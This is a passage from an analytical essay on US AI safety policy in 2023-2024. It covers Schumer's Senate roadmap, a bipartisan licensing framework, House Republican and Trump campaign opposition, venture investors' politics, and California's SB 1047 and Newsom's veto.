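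The roadmap also contains more about severe harm than some coverage implied. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (June 2024) reported that the roadmap "largely sidestepped" the threat to humans, and that the roadmap and its associated material mentioned existential risk just once. That count is too low. The introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios", and a passage on national security warns that AI could increase the risk from biological weapons. Another passage concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with human-level abilities across most kinds of thinking. Because experts disagree about what AGI is, the senators asked committees to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and then write a policy to match.

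Two of the ideas on national security are drastic. The senators wanted a framework for deciding when, or if, to control exports of powerful AI systems, and another for deciding when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Department of Energy classifies nuclear weapons data.

The senators encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that could not meet industry standards. They asked committees to determine when testing before release should be mandatory. They also preferred basing rules on a model's capabilities rather than a compute threshold, with substitute measures allowed where capability tests were inadequate.

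| | Speech, 21 June 2023 | Roadmap, 15 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Necessary, partly because fear of unsafe AI could halt innovation | For committees to design, without inhibiting innovation |
| Catastrophic risk | Loss of control and extreme misuse among the dangers; a forum on doomsday scenarios | Doomsday scenarios in the introduction; passages on biological weapons and AGI |
| Testing before release | No requirement | Encouragement to companies; committees to decide when to require it |
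| Explaining answers to users | Congress should require it | Committees to explore "if and when" a requirement is necessary |
| Licensing | No mention | No mention |
| Money | An open question | At least $32 billion a year outside defense |
| Form of legislation | Comprehensive, within months | Separate committee bills, some by the end of 2024 |

### How many recommendations would bind frontier developers

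Counting recommendations gives a rough measure of the senators' ambition if the counting rule is clear. Under a strict rule, a recommendation counts only if it meets two conditions. First, it must call for a legal duty that applies to a company because it builds or releases AI models. This excludes rules on particular uses or users of AI, on generated content such as deepfakes, and on personal or copyrighted data. Second, the senators must recommend the duty itself, rather than ask a committee to consider whether or when to impose it.

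By this rule, the roadmap contains no recommendations that would bind frontier developers. The closest is the senators' statement that the federal government "must ensure appropriate testing and evaluation" of the AI it buys, but a developer could avoid that testing by not selling to the government.

Without the second condition, the count rises to about seven:

- a risk regime based on models' capabilities
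- compulsory evaluation before deployment, in circumstances that committees would specify
- liability standards for developers
- public transparency requirements
- export controls on powerful systems
- classification of the most dangerous systems
- a policy framework for AGI

Splitting or merging these passages differently would change the total slightly, but the zero depends less on how they are divided. The senators' caution was also selective, since elsewhere in the roadmap they gave outright support to a comprehensive federal privacy law.

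Under the strict rule, Schumer's earlier texts score a little higher. The April 2023 announcement includes at least one binding duty, independent testing. The June speech also includes one, a requirement to explain answers, although that was more about transparency than preventing severe harm.

### The reception

Of the groups concerned with catastrophic AI risks, the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for laws against them, criticized the roadmap most bluntly. In *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), its director, Jason Green-Lowe, objected that a year of listening sessions had produced no draft legislation, and said that "the roadmap has no destination". The Future of Life Institute, another of these groups, was more polite. Its *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) praises the senators' grasp of the questions, then asks Congress for two measures they had left out: licenses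 for the most advanced general-purpose systems, and independent auditors with the power to block a release.

Most of the other critics had different complaints. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected about twenty responses, many from civil rights and consumer groups. The law professor Spencer Overton counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. The directors of the AI Now Institute called the forums "a stalling tactic" that had diverted momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. These groups wanted action on discrimination, surveillance, workers' rights and the market power of large companies. Rules about biological weapons would not have satisfied them, so their disappointment is weak evidence of a retreat on frontier safety.

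IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, commended the roadmap. IBM had reason to welcome it, since its privacy chief, Christina Montgomery, had told participants at one of Schumer's briefings that the country did not need a licensing regime, an IBM colleague of hers told Roll Call. A representative of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that the roadmap did not call for a single federal AI agency. But Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, thought the senators had conceded too much to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", citing export controls and classification as examples.

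*The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024), published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports a common sentiment that the roadmap was "woefully light on details" but calls it a crucial step toward regulation. It also records Schumer's reply that the roadmap was supposed to inform committees and never to produce legislation itself. According to The Hill, Schumer said at a press conference, "We're not kicking the ball down the road," and added that committees had always been the next logical step.

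That reply is half right. Schumer did say in June 2023 that committees would be the key drivers, but he also said that the usual path would not produce the right policies in time, and he promised to work for comprehensive legislation. By May 2024 he was saying that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan", as Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* reports. He had also lowered his hopes for the year. Alder's *Schumer says AI roadmap coming soon* quotes him that month as saying that some things might get done by the end of the year, but "not everything, maybe not most".

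### A licensing proposal from the same spring

Schumer's group had a stronger proposal to draw on. On 16 April 2024, a month before the roadmap came out, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King sent the group a letter with a framework attached. Senator Reed's office called it the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme AI risks.

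The letter and framework, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), set out duties at three stages. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would report large customers and verify their identities. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and protect the model from theft. Before release, they would undergo an evaluation limited to those four threats and obtain a license. Licenses would be tiered, so a low-risk model might qualify for open release while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. The senators left open who should run the system, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a coordinating body like the one that reviews foreign investments.

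By the strict rule used above, the framework contains at least four binding duties on developers: notification, safeguards, cybersecurity and licensing. It covered fewer models than the Hawley-Blumenthal framework, which would have applied to models such as GPT-4. Romney's group used the compute threshold from Biden's executive order and referred to models "developed in the future". Still, licensing had Republican sponsors in the Senate seven months after its supposed high point.

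The framework became a bill only after the election. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* reports that the group, with Hassan, a Democrat, as a fifth sponsor, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* is dated 20 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended and its unpassed bills lapsed. The advocacy group ARI welcomed the bill as a "launchpad for action next Congress" in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The sponsors can hardly have expected to pass it in the time left, but they did publish their most detailed safety proposal six weeks after Trump won.

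### The bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent

Executive action created the AI Safety Institute, so a new president could close or change it. A bipartisan bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have established it in law. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists Young, Rounds and Schumer, three of the four senators who wrote the roadmap, among the bill's sponsors.

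The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act moved slowly through the Senate. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced it in April 2024, and the committee removed it from the agenda of a May meeting, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 31 July, according to its *Executive Session* (2024). More than 45 companies, technology organizations and AI safety groups had urged its passage that week, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. The bill did not reach the full Senate's calendar until 18 December, and FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) shows no later action on it.

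The institute's standards would have been voluntary, as Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) notes, so the bill would have protected government capacity without adding to developers' duties. Its passage through committee fits Leicht's argument that public institutions meet less resistance than binding rules do. The Center for AI Policy had dismissed the roadmap, but about eleven weeks later its *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024) commended the committee for approving this bill and three others.

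Schumer took the committee votes as a sign that the roadmap was working. The next day, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts*, he counted at least five AI bills that had moved within two weeks. The full Senate had passed one of them, a bill on sexually explicit deepfakes. Other senators had blocked two bills on deepfakes in election advertising on the floor.

### Lower ambition, or the same position?

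Schumer, who controlled the Senate's agenda, never proposed licensing in either of his 2023 frameworks, so its absence from the May 2024 roadmap shows that the leadership declined to take it up, not that the leadership abandoned it. Arguments that the roadmap lowered the Senate's ambition usually start from the Hawley-Blumenthal framework, which did include licensing, but Hawley and Blumenthal did not write the roadmap.

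The roadmap is a smaller retreat when compared with Schumer's own speech. Innovation came first in both. The roadmap turned the requirement that AI systems explain their answers into a question for committees, and it replaced comprehensive legislation with a set of separate bills. On catastrophic risk, the roadmap went further than the speech, if anything, because it has specific ideas about AGI, export controls and classification, while the speech had only general warnings.

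Even the fall that did occur may partly reflect the difference between the two kinds of document. In June 2023 Schumer presented what he called "my framework and my vision". The roadmap needed the agreement of two Republicans, Rounds and Young, and covered only areas of consensus. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, complained that compromise had whittled it down. Schumer could therefore have ended up with weaker text even if his own views had not changed.

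On frontier safety, then, the roadmap is better read as a continuation of Schumer's 2023 framework. The main thing he gave up between June 2023 and May 2024 was the promise of one large law.

The surviving comments mention the coming election but give little support to the idea that senators trimmed their proposals because they expected Trump to win. On the day the roadmap was released, Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024) warned that a change of administration or of Congress could derail the roadmap's goals. The Future of Life Institute made a similar point in June to argue for moving faster. Romney thought his own proposal was unlikely to pass that year because the Senate moves "as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year. Election years slow bills regardless of who is leading in the polls, so the delay alone cannot show that anyone anticipated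 the result.

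## House Republicans and the Trump campaign before the vote

About a month after the Senate roadmap came out, Republican leaders in the House rejected it. By then, Donald Trump had been promising for six months to cancel the 2023 executive order. Both actions suggest that the retreat began before the election on 5 November 2024, but they may have depended on the election, since they happened during the presidential campaign and Trump was a candidate.

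### The June 2024 meeting

In June 2024 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, met Republican committee chairs and the Republican members of the House's AI group to discuss their approach to AI. A person in the room told Axios that members opposed both the executive order and the roadmap. House Republicans would not support bills that set up agencies, required licenses, spent money on research, favored one technology over another, encouraged lawsuits against developers or created "burdens on new developers".

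That list rules out licensing, new liability and any new oversight body. It does not mention testing or reporting, though either could count as a burden on developers.

Fox News also quoted an unnamed person in the room, possibly the same one, but Scalise confirmed the main points on the record. He said there was "no consensus right now", and he objected to a new regulatory structure and to spending billions of dollars on work that private companies were already doing. He said new rules would "solve a problem that doesn't exist", though he was willing to look at gaps in existing law. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House's AI task force, said Scalise had made clear his position on universal licensing and new agencies. French Hill of Arkansas, another task force member, wanted Congress to take a sector-by-sector approach and thought a broad scheme like the European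 Union's was premature.

Scalise's main argument was about China. He asked why the United States would want to "cede ground" to it by impeding its own industry. Kraus cites two events as signs of fiercer competition with China, but they happened in autumn 2024 and January 2025, too late to explain what Scalise said in June. His remark does not show that fear of China produced his position, since a politician who already disliked regulation would also find the argument useful.

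Todd Young, one of the two Republicans who wrote the roadmap, played down the dispute. He told Axios that he and Scalise agreed on "no new bureaucratic agency, no heavy-handed licensing regime", and that every AI bill with a chance in the Senate that year fit those views. The roadmap indeed never mentions licensing, but it called for $32 billion a year, and the House members had refused to spend on research. Young's spokesperson described two of the bills he was sponsoring, including the one to put the AI Safety Institute into law, as "base hits" that authorized no new funds.

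Young could not speak for the whole Senate, where Republicans disagreed about licensing. The House leadership had ruled it out. Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, had proposed licensing for frontier models in April, and in June Richard Blumenthal was still telling Axios that he and Josh Hawley would probably introduce their own licensing bill within a couple of months. But a spokesperson for Senator Mike Lee, who had his own conservative AI working group, praised Scalise for resisting "rushed" regulation.

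Ted Lieu, the Democrat who co-chaired the House task force with Obernolte, said in a statement that he was surprised at "how unfamiliar Majority Leader Scalise is" with its work. He said that members of both parties on the task force wanted to encourage innovation while reducing potential harms, and that they were focusing on national security and American competitiveness, as Speaker Mike Johnson had asked. Lieu did not say that the task force favored licensing or a new agency.

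Axios added that the parties had less reason to cooperate as the election and possible changes of control in both chambers drew closer, because each wanted to blame the other for the lack of progress. Like the general slowness of election years, this effect doesn't depend on who is winning. It explains a stalled bill better than it explains Scalise's position, because he objected to regulation itself.

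Whether the meeting marks a retreat depends on where House Republicans stood before it. The Senate had an earlier high point in the Hawley-Blumenthal framework of September 2023, but Scalise's remarks do not suggest that he had ever favored a licensing law. Johnson had spoken against overregulating AI companies in May, at a forum organized by Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the defense software company Palantir and a supporter of Trump's campaign. The meeting shows that a licensing bill faced a serious obstacle in the House five months before the vote, but not that the obstacle was new.

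### Trump's pledge and the party platform

Trump promised to "cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023. The sentence appears about fourteen minutes into the transcript in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Holds a Campaign Rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa* (2023). In the same sentence he promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, and to do it on his first day. Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* gives the same date and wording.

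Biden had signed the order only 33 days before Trump promised to cancel it. Its most important safety rule, a reporting duty for frontier developers, had not yet taken effect, and the Commerce Department was not due to impose it until late January. The Senate's forum on doomsday scenarios was four days away. If a public promise by the leading Republican candidate counts as part of the retreat, the retreat overlapped with the high point of safety policy.

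Trump's reason had little to do with frontier models, though. He presented the order as a censorship measure, during a longer attack on Biden's treatment of political opponents. Just before the pledge, he claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary had admitted to "weaponizing" AI against citizens for their political speech. He did not mention testing, reporting, computing power or the burden on companies in that passage.

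By the following summer the party had a second reason to oppose the order. The platform of the Republican Party (2024) promises to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The platform instead supports AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The AI passage is two sentences long and comes between passages on cryptocurrency and space in a chapter on the economy. None of the twenty numbered promises at the front of the platform concerns AI. According to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024* (2024), a committee of the Republican National Committee approved the text on 8 July, and convention delegates adopted it a week later.

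Between December and July, the promise stayed the same, but the argument for it grew to include innovation, which is closer to what Scalise had said in June. The argument was older than the campaign. *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* (2024), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, traces the platform to Trump's first term. In February 2019 he signed an order that aimed to reduce barriers to the use of AI. In November 2020 his budget office told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach" and to consider whether they could do without new regulations. That guidance came two years before ChatGPT, so by 2024 Trump was mostly returning to his earlier policy.

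Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, gives a simpler reason in *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, where he calls the AI passage "an unsurprising backlash" against a president who had tried to make AI law by decree. Neither reason depends on an estimate of Trump's chances of winning. But a party has a motive to attack its opponent's executive order during a campaign whether or not it expects to win, so the backlash is still connected to the election.

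Some Republicans in Congress still supported licensing months after Trump's pledge of 2 December 2023, which suggests that the pledge did not set the position for his whole party. Romney and Moran published their framework more than four months after the pledge, and Hawley was still planning a licensing bill six months after it. Romney was a longtime critic of Trump, so his position is weak evidence about the party, but Hawley was usually an ally. The pledge may have had more influence in the House, but showing this would require evidence that particular House members supported the order or licensing in autumn 2023 and then stopped.

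### The venture investors

In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, a hostile opinion piece, dates the firm's turn to politics to December 2023, when Horowitz announced that it would start giving money to "techno-optimist" candidates. Karpf writes that by July 2024 the firm had given nearly $50 million to political committees, most of it to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee that year.

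On 5 July the two founders published a policy statement, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They argue that government has become hostile to startups, which they call "Little Tech", and that large companies use regulation to keep smaller rivals out. In one of their six examples, they say that regulators used investigations and threats to hobble the blockchain industry and were getting permission to do the same to AI. The other examples include bank accounts, company acquisitions, government purchasing and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains. They name no candidate and promise to support or oppose politicians "regardless of party".

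Eleven days later, Horowitz and Andreessen backed Trump. Their firm's page for the podcast, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), is dated 16 July and describes a comparison of the candidates' policies on startups, cryptocurrency, AI and taxes. Horowitz said on the podcast that for Little Tech, Trump was "actually the right choice", according to SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024). The same day, *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reported that both planned to donate a significant amount to his campaign.

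The executive order was one of the Andreessen Horowitz founders' main complaints. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) reports that they believed it would regulate who could operate the fastest supercomputers, and that Andreessen warned of "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of large companies protected by the government. The founders overstated the order's reach, since its reporting rules gave officials no power to decide who could run a computer. They may have been objecting to where they thought the rules would lead.

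They also cared about taxes and cryptocurrency, so the endorsement is weak evidence of how much they cared about AI policy. It also came too late to explain the House meeting, because Scalise had stated his position in June and Trump's new backers in the technology industry did not commit until July. They could still have influenced Republicans earlier and in private. Helberg, for example, was already explaining House Republicans' views to Axios in June, describing them as engaged in "watchful waiting". In July his name appeared on a list of Trump supporters that the investor David Sacks posted online and Fortune (2024) reproduced. This connects the campaign's backers to House Republicans before the endorsements, but it does not show who persuaded whom.

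### Whether positions moved with the odds

Under the anticipation model, opposition to safety rules should have grown as Trump's perceived chances of winning rose and paused when they fell. This can be checked roughly against his price on Polymarket, which rose after the assassination attempt on 13 July and fell in August and September, according to Cutting and colleagues.

| Date | Move | Stated reason | Position in the race |
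|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | Trump pledges to cancel the order | Censorship | Six weeks before the first Republican caucuses |
| June 2024 | House leaders reject the order, the roadmap and licensing | Innovation, cost, China | Before the rise that followed the shooting |
| 5 July 2024 | Andreessen and Horowitz publish their agenda | Hostility to startups | Before that rise |
| 8 July 2024 | Republican committee approves the platform | Innovation, "Leftwing ideas" | Before that rise |
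| 16 July 2024 | Andreessen and Horowitz endorse Trump | Taxes, AI, cryptocurrency | Three days after the shooting |
| Early October 2024 | Horowitz plans a donation to Harris | Personal friendship | After the falls in Trump's price |

The last two rows fit the idea that positions followed the odds. The founders backed Trump while his price was rising, and Horowitz decided to donate to Harris after it had fallen. But Fortune (2024) reports that Horowitz told his staff the donation was personal, because he and his wife had known Harris for years. The firm had also set out its complaints about AI regulators on 5 July, eight days before the shooting, and Martin Casado, a partner in the firm, had already been one of the skeptics at the Senate's forum the previous December. The rise in Trump's price may therefore have affected the choice of candidate without affecting the firm's view of AI rules.

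The earlier rows fit this explanation less well. Trump made his pledge before any Republican had voted in the primaries, and the House leaders took their position before the events that moved the market that summer. Trump's chances could also have been rising slowly in the spring of 2024, and a House member who watched the polls might have noticed, but Scalise, Obernolte and Hill did not mention a future Trump administration in anything they said about the meeting.

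The model also fits some of these people badly. A candidate who promises to repeal an order does so to help himself win, and he can make that promise whether his chance of winning is 30% or 70%. A House Republican in June 2024 likewise had reasons to stay close to Trump even if he expected Trump to lose, since Trump led the party and had influence over its voters. That would still be an effect of the campaign on AI policy, but it would depend on Trump's hold on his party, which can be strong even when his chances in November are poor.

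Most of these positions also could not change gradually with the election odds. A platform either promises repeal or doesn't, and the party writes one every four years, in time for the convention. Scalise had ruled out licensing completely by June, so his position on it could not harden further when Trump won. A better test would use a measure that can change gradually, such as the number of House Republicans who sponsored binding AI bills each month.

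The six rows are also not six independent observations. Three of them fall within twelve days in July, when the convention and the campaign would have produced many announcements whatever the market was doing. Counting those three as one event and leaving out the personal donation leaves three events. If Trump's odds were rising half the time, three unrelated events would all fall in rising periods one time in eight by chance, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence that politicians were following the odds. The mixed result here is weaker evidence still, but it cannot rule the idea out.

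### The House task force

On 20 February 2024, Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced a House task force on AI with twelve members from each party, chaired by Obernolte and co-chaired by Lieu. According to the announcement (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024), the task force would explore how America could keep leading the world in AI innovation "while considering guardrails that may be appropriate". The House leaders of both parties were therefore putting leadership in AI ahead of guardrails more than eight months before the vote.

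The task force delivered its report on 17 December 2024, six weeks after Trump's victory. That left limited time to change course in response to the result, since 24 members from two parties had to be able to accept the text. Most of the work must have come earlier, and Jeffries said that members had worked on it "over the past year".

The task force's February and December announcements differ a little. In February the leaders promised a report with "guiding principles, forward-looking recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals". The description in the December release, Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, keeps the principles and recommendations but omits the policy proposals. Obernolte said in February that the report would detail "the regulatory standards and congressional actions needed" to protect consumers and encourage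 investment. In December he called it a roadmap for Congress with the same two goals, and did not mention regulatory standards. Johnson mentioned guardrails in February but not in December. Jeffries and Lieu, the two Democrats, still mentioned them in December.

These changes suggest that ambitions fell, especially among the Republicans, but they do not show when. The promised policy proposals could have disappeared after Scalise's meeting in June, after the election, or only when someone shortened a press release. The June meeting is at least a plausible cause, because Obernolte was already planning around what the leadership would allow. He told Fox News at the time that he had "a short list" of "easy, basic bills" that he thought the House could pass that year, and that he would discuss them with Scalise.

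The task force's position on licensing and new agencies was probably set before the vote. The majority leader had ruled both out, the Republican chair had publicly acknowledged this, and half of the members were Republicans. Even if Harris had won, a bipartisan House report would have been very unlikely to support a federal AI license.

The election could more easily have affected the rest of the task force's report, such as how firmly it supported the government's existing work on AI safety. Right after the vote, the R Street Institute described a heated debate in Congress over legislation to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, and said it was unclear whether Republicans would accept a body that Biden had created. Drafts from before and after 5 November would show whether the task force's members changed anything in the six weeks between the vote and the report's publication.

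## California's SB 1047 and the September 2024 veto

While House Republicans were ruling out a federal license, both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, at the end of August 2024. Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that Congress had never managed to pass such a bill. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, 37 days before the presidential election.

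### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would update the compute figures every year, but the dollar figures would change only with inflation.

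The bill's main duties concerned "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take several steps before training a covered model: secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol that described its tests. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. They could not have released a model if an unreasonable risk of critical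 harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

SB 1047's ban on risky releases went well beyond the reporting duties in Biden's order. But the bill was less strict than the licensing frameworks proposed in the US Senate, because developers would not have needed permission to train or release a model.

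Only the attorney general could sue to enforce the bill's safety duties. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum for a first violation was about $10 million. The attorney general could also seek a court order to stop a violation, and the bill did not require harm to have occurred first. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting dangers could go to court themselves.

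### What the amendments removed

The bill had been stricter in June. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, describes a version that would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' compliance and accredit auditors. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from one of those auditors before releasing a model. The bill would also have required developers' safety protocols to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, and companies selling access to covered models to publish a uniform price list.

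By the end of August all of these provisions were gone. "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", which brought the bill closer to existing law. Kohler and Klaus note that AI developers already owe the public reasonable care under the common law of torts. Auditors would still report on a developer's compliance but would no longer have to approve it before a release. Wiener also dropped the original bill's perjury penalties, which Kohler and Klaus consider extraneous. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the bill left the Assembly's Appropriations Committee in August with significant changes.

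Other changes strengthened the bill. Annual audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have to publish a redacted safety protocol. The June version only required them to send it to the new office. Overall, the changes reduced the state's control over releases but gave the public more information.

The amendments fit industry pressure better than fading fear of catastrophe, because the bill kept its most speculative clauses. Developers would still have had to prepare for a shutdown and report any model that acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. The legislature removed a proposed regulator and the requirements for a certificate and a price list, several of them after the developer Anthropic had asked for changes in July. However, a sponsor looking for votes would probably have made similar concessions.

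### The votes

The committee and Senate results below come from *Votes* by LegiScan, which tracks state legislation. The final Assembly count comes from the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which is more reliable than press reports, which give differing totals.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
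| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| Mid-August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves the bill with major amendments | Passed |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's version | Passed |
| 9 September | Legislature presents the bill to Newsom | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

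SB 1047 still had broad support in August, but less than in May. According to the Assembly's journal, 77 members voted on the housing bill just before SB 1047 and only 64 voted on SB 1047 itself, so about a dozen members who were probably in the building chose not to take a side. The comparison with the Senate's 32–1 vote in May is rough, because the two chambers have different members and voted on different versions, but opposition clearly grew over the summer even as the bill became milder.

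Party does not explain the opposition well. All the bill's sponsors were Democrats, but Devon Mathis, a Republican, spoke for it on the floor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The journal does not list parties, but matching its names to party affiliations shows that seven Democrats and nine Republicans voted no, and two Republicans, Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes.

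The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. In the 80-seat Assembly, that required 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

### The Democrats who asked for a veto

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House urged the governor to veto SB 1047, which Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* calls an "admittedly unusual move". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, led the group. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa.

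Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* quotes the members' main arguments against SB 1047. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", so the bill would hold companies to standards that did not exist yet. They thought it focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected visible problems such as misinformation and deepfakes. They also expected it to hurt open-source developers, who publish their models for others to modify, and to create unnecessary risks for California's economy.

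Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". Politico suggested that she had a personal motive, because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Pelosi denied this and said her position had "nothing to do with elections". That motive would not explain the other eight.

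Wiener had already answered Lofgren on 11 August. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) disputed several of her claims and argued that innovation and public safety were complementary goals. By the end of August, the bill's supporters also had a fairly good reply to concerns about open source. The shutdown duty applied only to models that a developer controlled, so developers would not have needed a way to shut down copies that others had downloaded. But Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which develops the open-source Firefox browser, still feared that a developer who had tested a model properly could be liable for what someone else did with a modified copy.

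The committee staff had seen a version of this problem in June. The bill made a developer responsible for modified copies of its model until someone else's fine-tuning passed almost a third of the original training compute. The staff supported the bill in their analysis, but they doubted that a developer could guarantee its model's safety after that much further training by others. OpenAI reported that even 50 to 100 training examples could begin to change a model's behavior.

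Industry groups also asked for a veto. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms the bill targeted "theoretical" because nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties, but said the damage to California's economy was "all too real". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's objections and a statement by Khanna in its own letter (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*). Business lobbyists who may have wanted no regulation at all were therefore using the Democrats' criticism of the bill.

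Elon Musk supported the bill, and Marc Andreessen publicly thanked Newsom for vetoing it. Two of Trump's best-known backers in the technology industry thus disagreed about the country's main frontier safety bill, and Andreessen was on the same side as Pelosi. An explanation based on Trump and his allies cannot easily account for these positions.

Local economic interests explain more of the Democratic opposition to SB 1047. Lofgren, Khanna and Eshoo represented San Jose, Santa Clara and Palo Alto, in or near Silicon Valley, which gave these Democrats a reason to oppose the bill regardless of who would win in November. Their technical objections may still have been sincere, and some were good.

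### What Newsom wrote

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

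These two complaints would lead to different laws, because the bill covered too few models if small ones can be just as dangerous, but too much if basic uses of large models do not need strict rules. Newsom may have wanted a law based on risk regardless of model size, but he did not describe how it would work. He also called for adaptability without mentioning that the bill required a state agency to update the compute thresholds every year. He had a stronger point about cost, because the agency could not have lowered the $100 million threshold to cover a cheap but dangerous model.

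Newsom's other main objection was to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but presumably meant evidence about how quickly and in what ways models were becoming dangerous. The legislature's own staff had admitted that this evidence was thin. In their June analysis, they estimated that the bill's threshold was roughly ten times the computing power of any existing model, thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to cause a critical harm, and acknowledged that models above the threshold might turn out to be "completely harmless".

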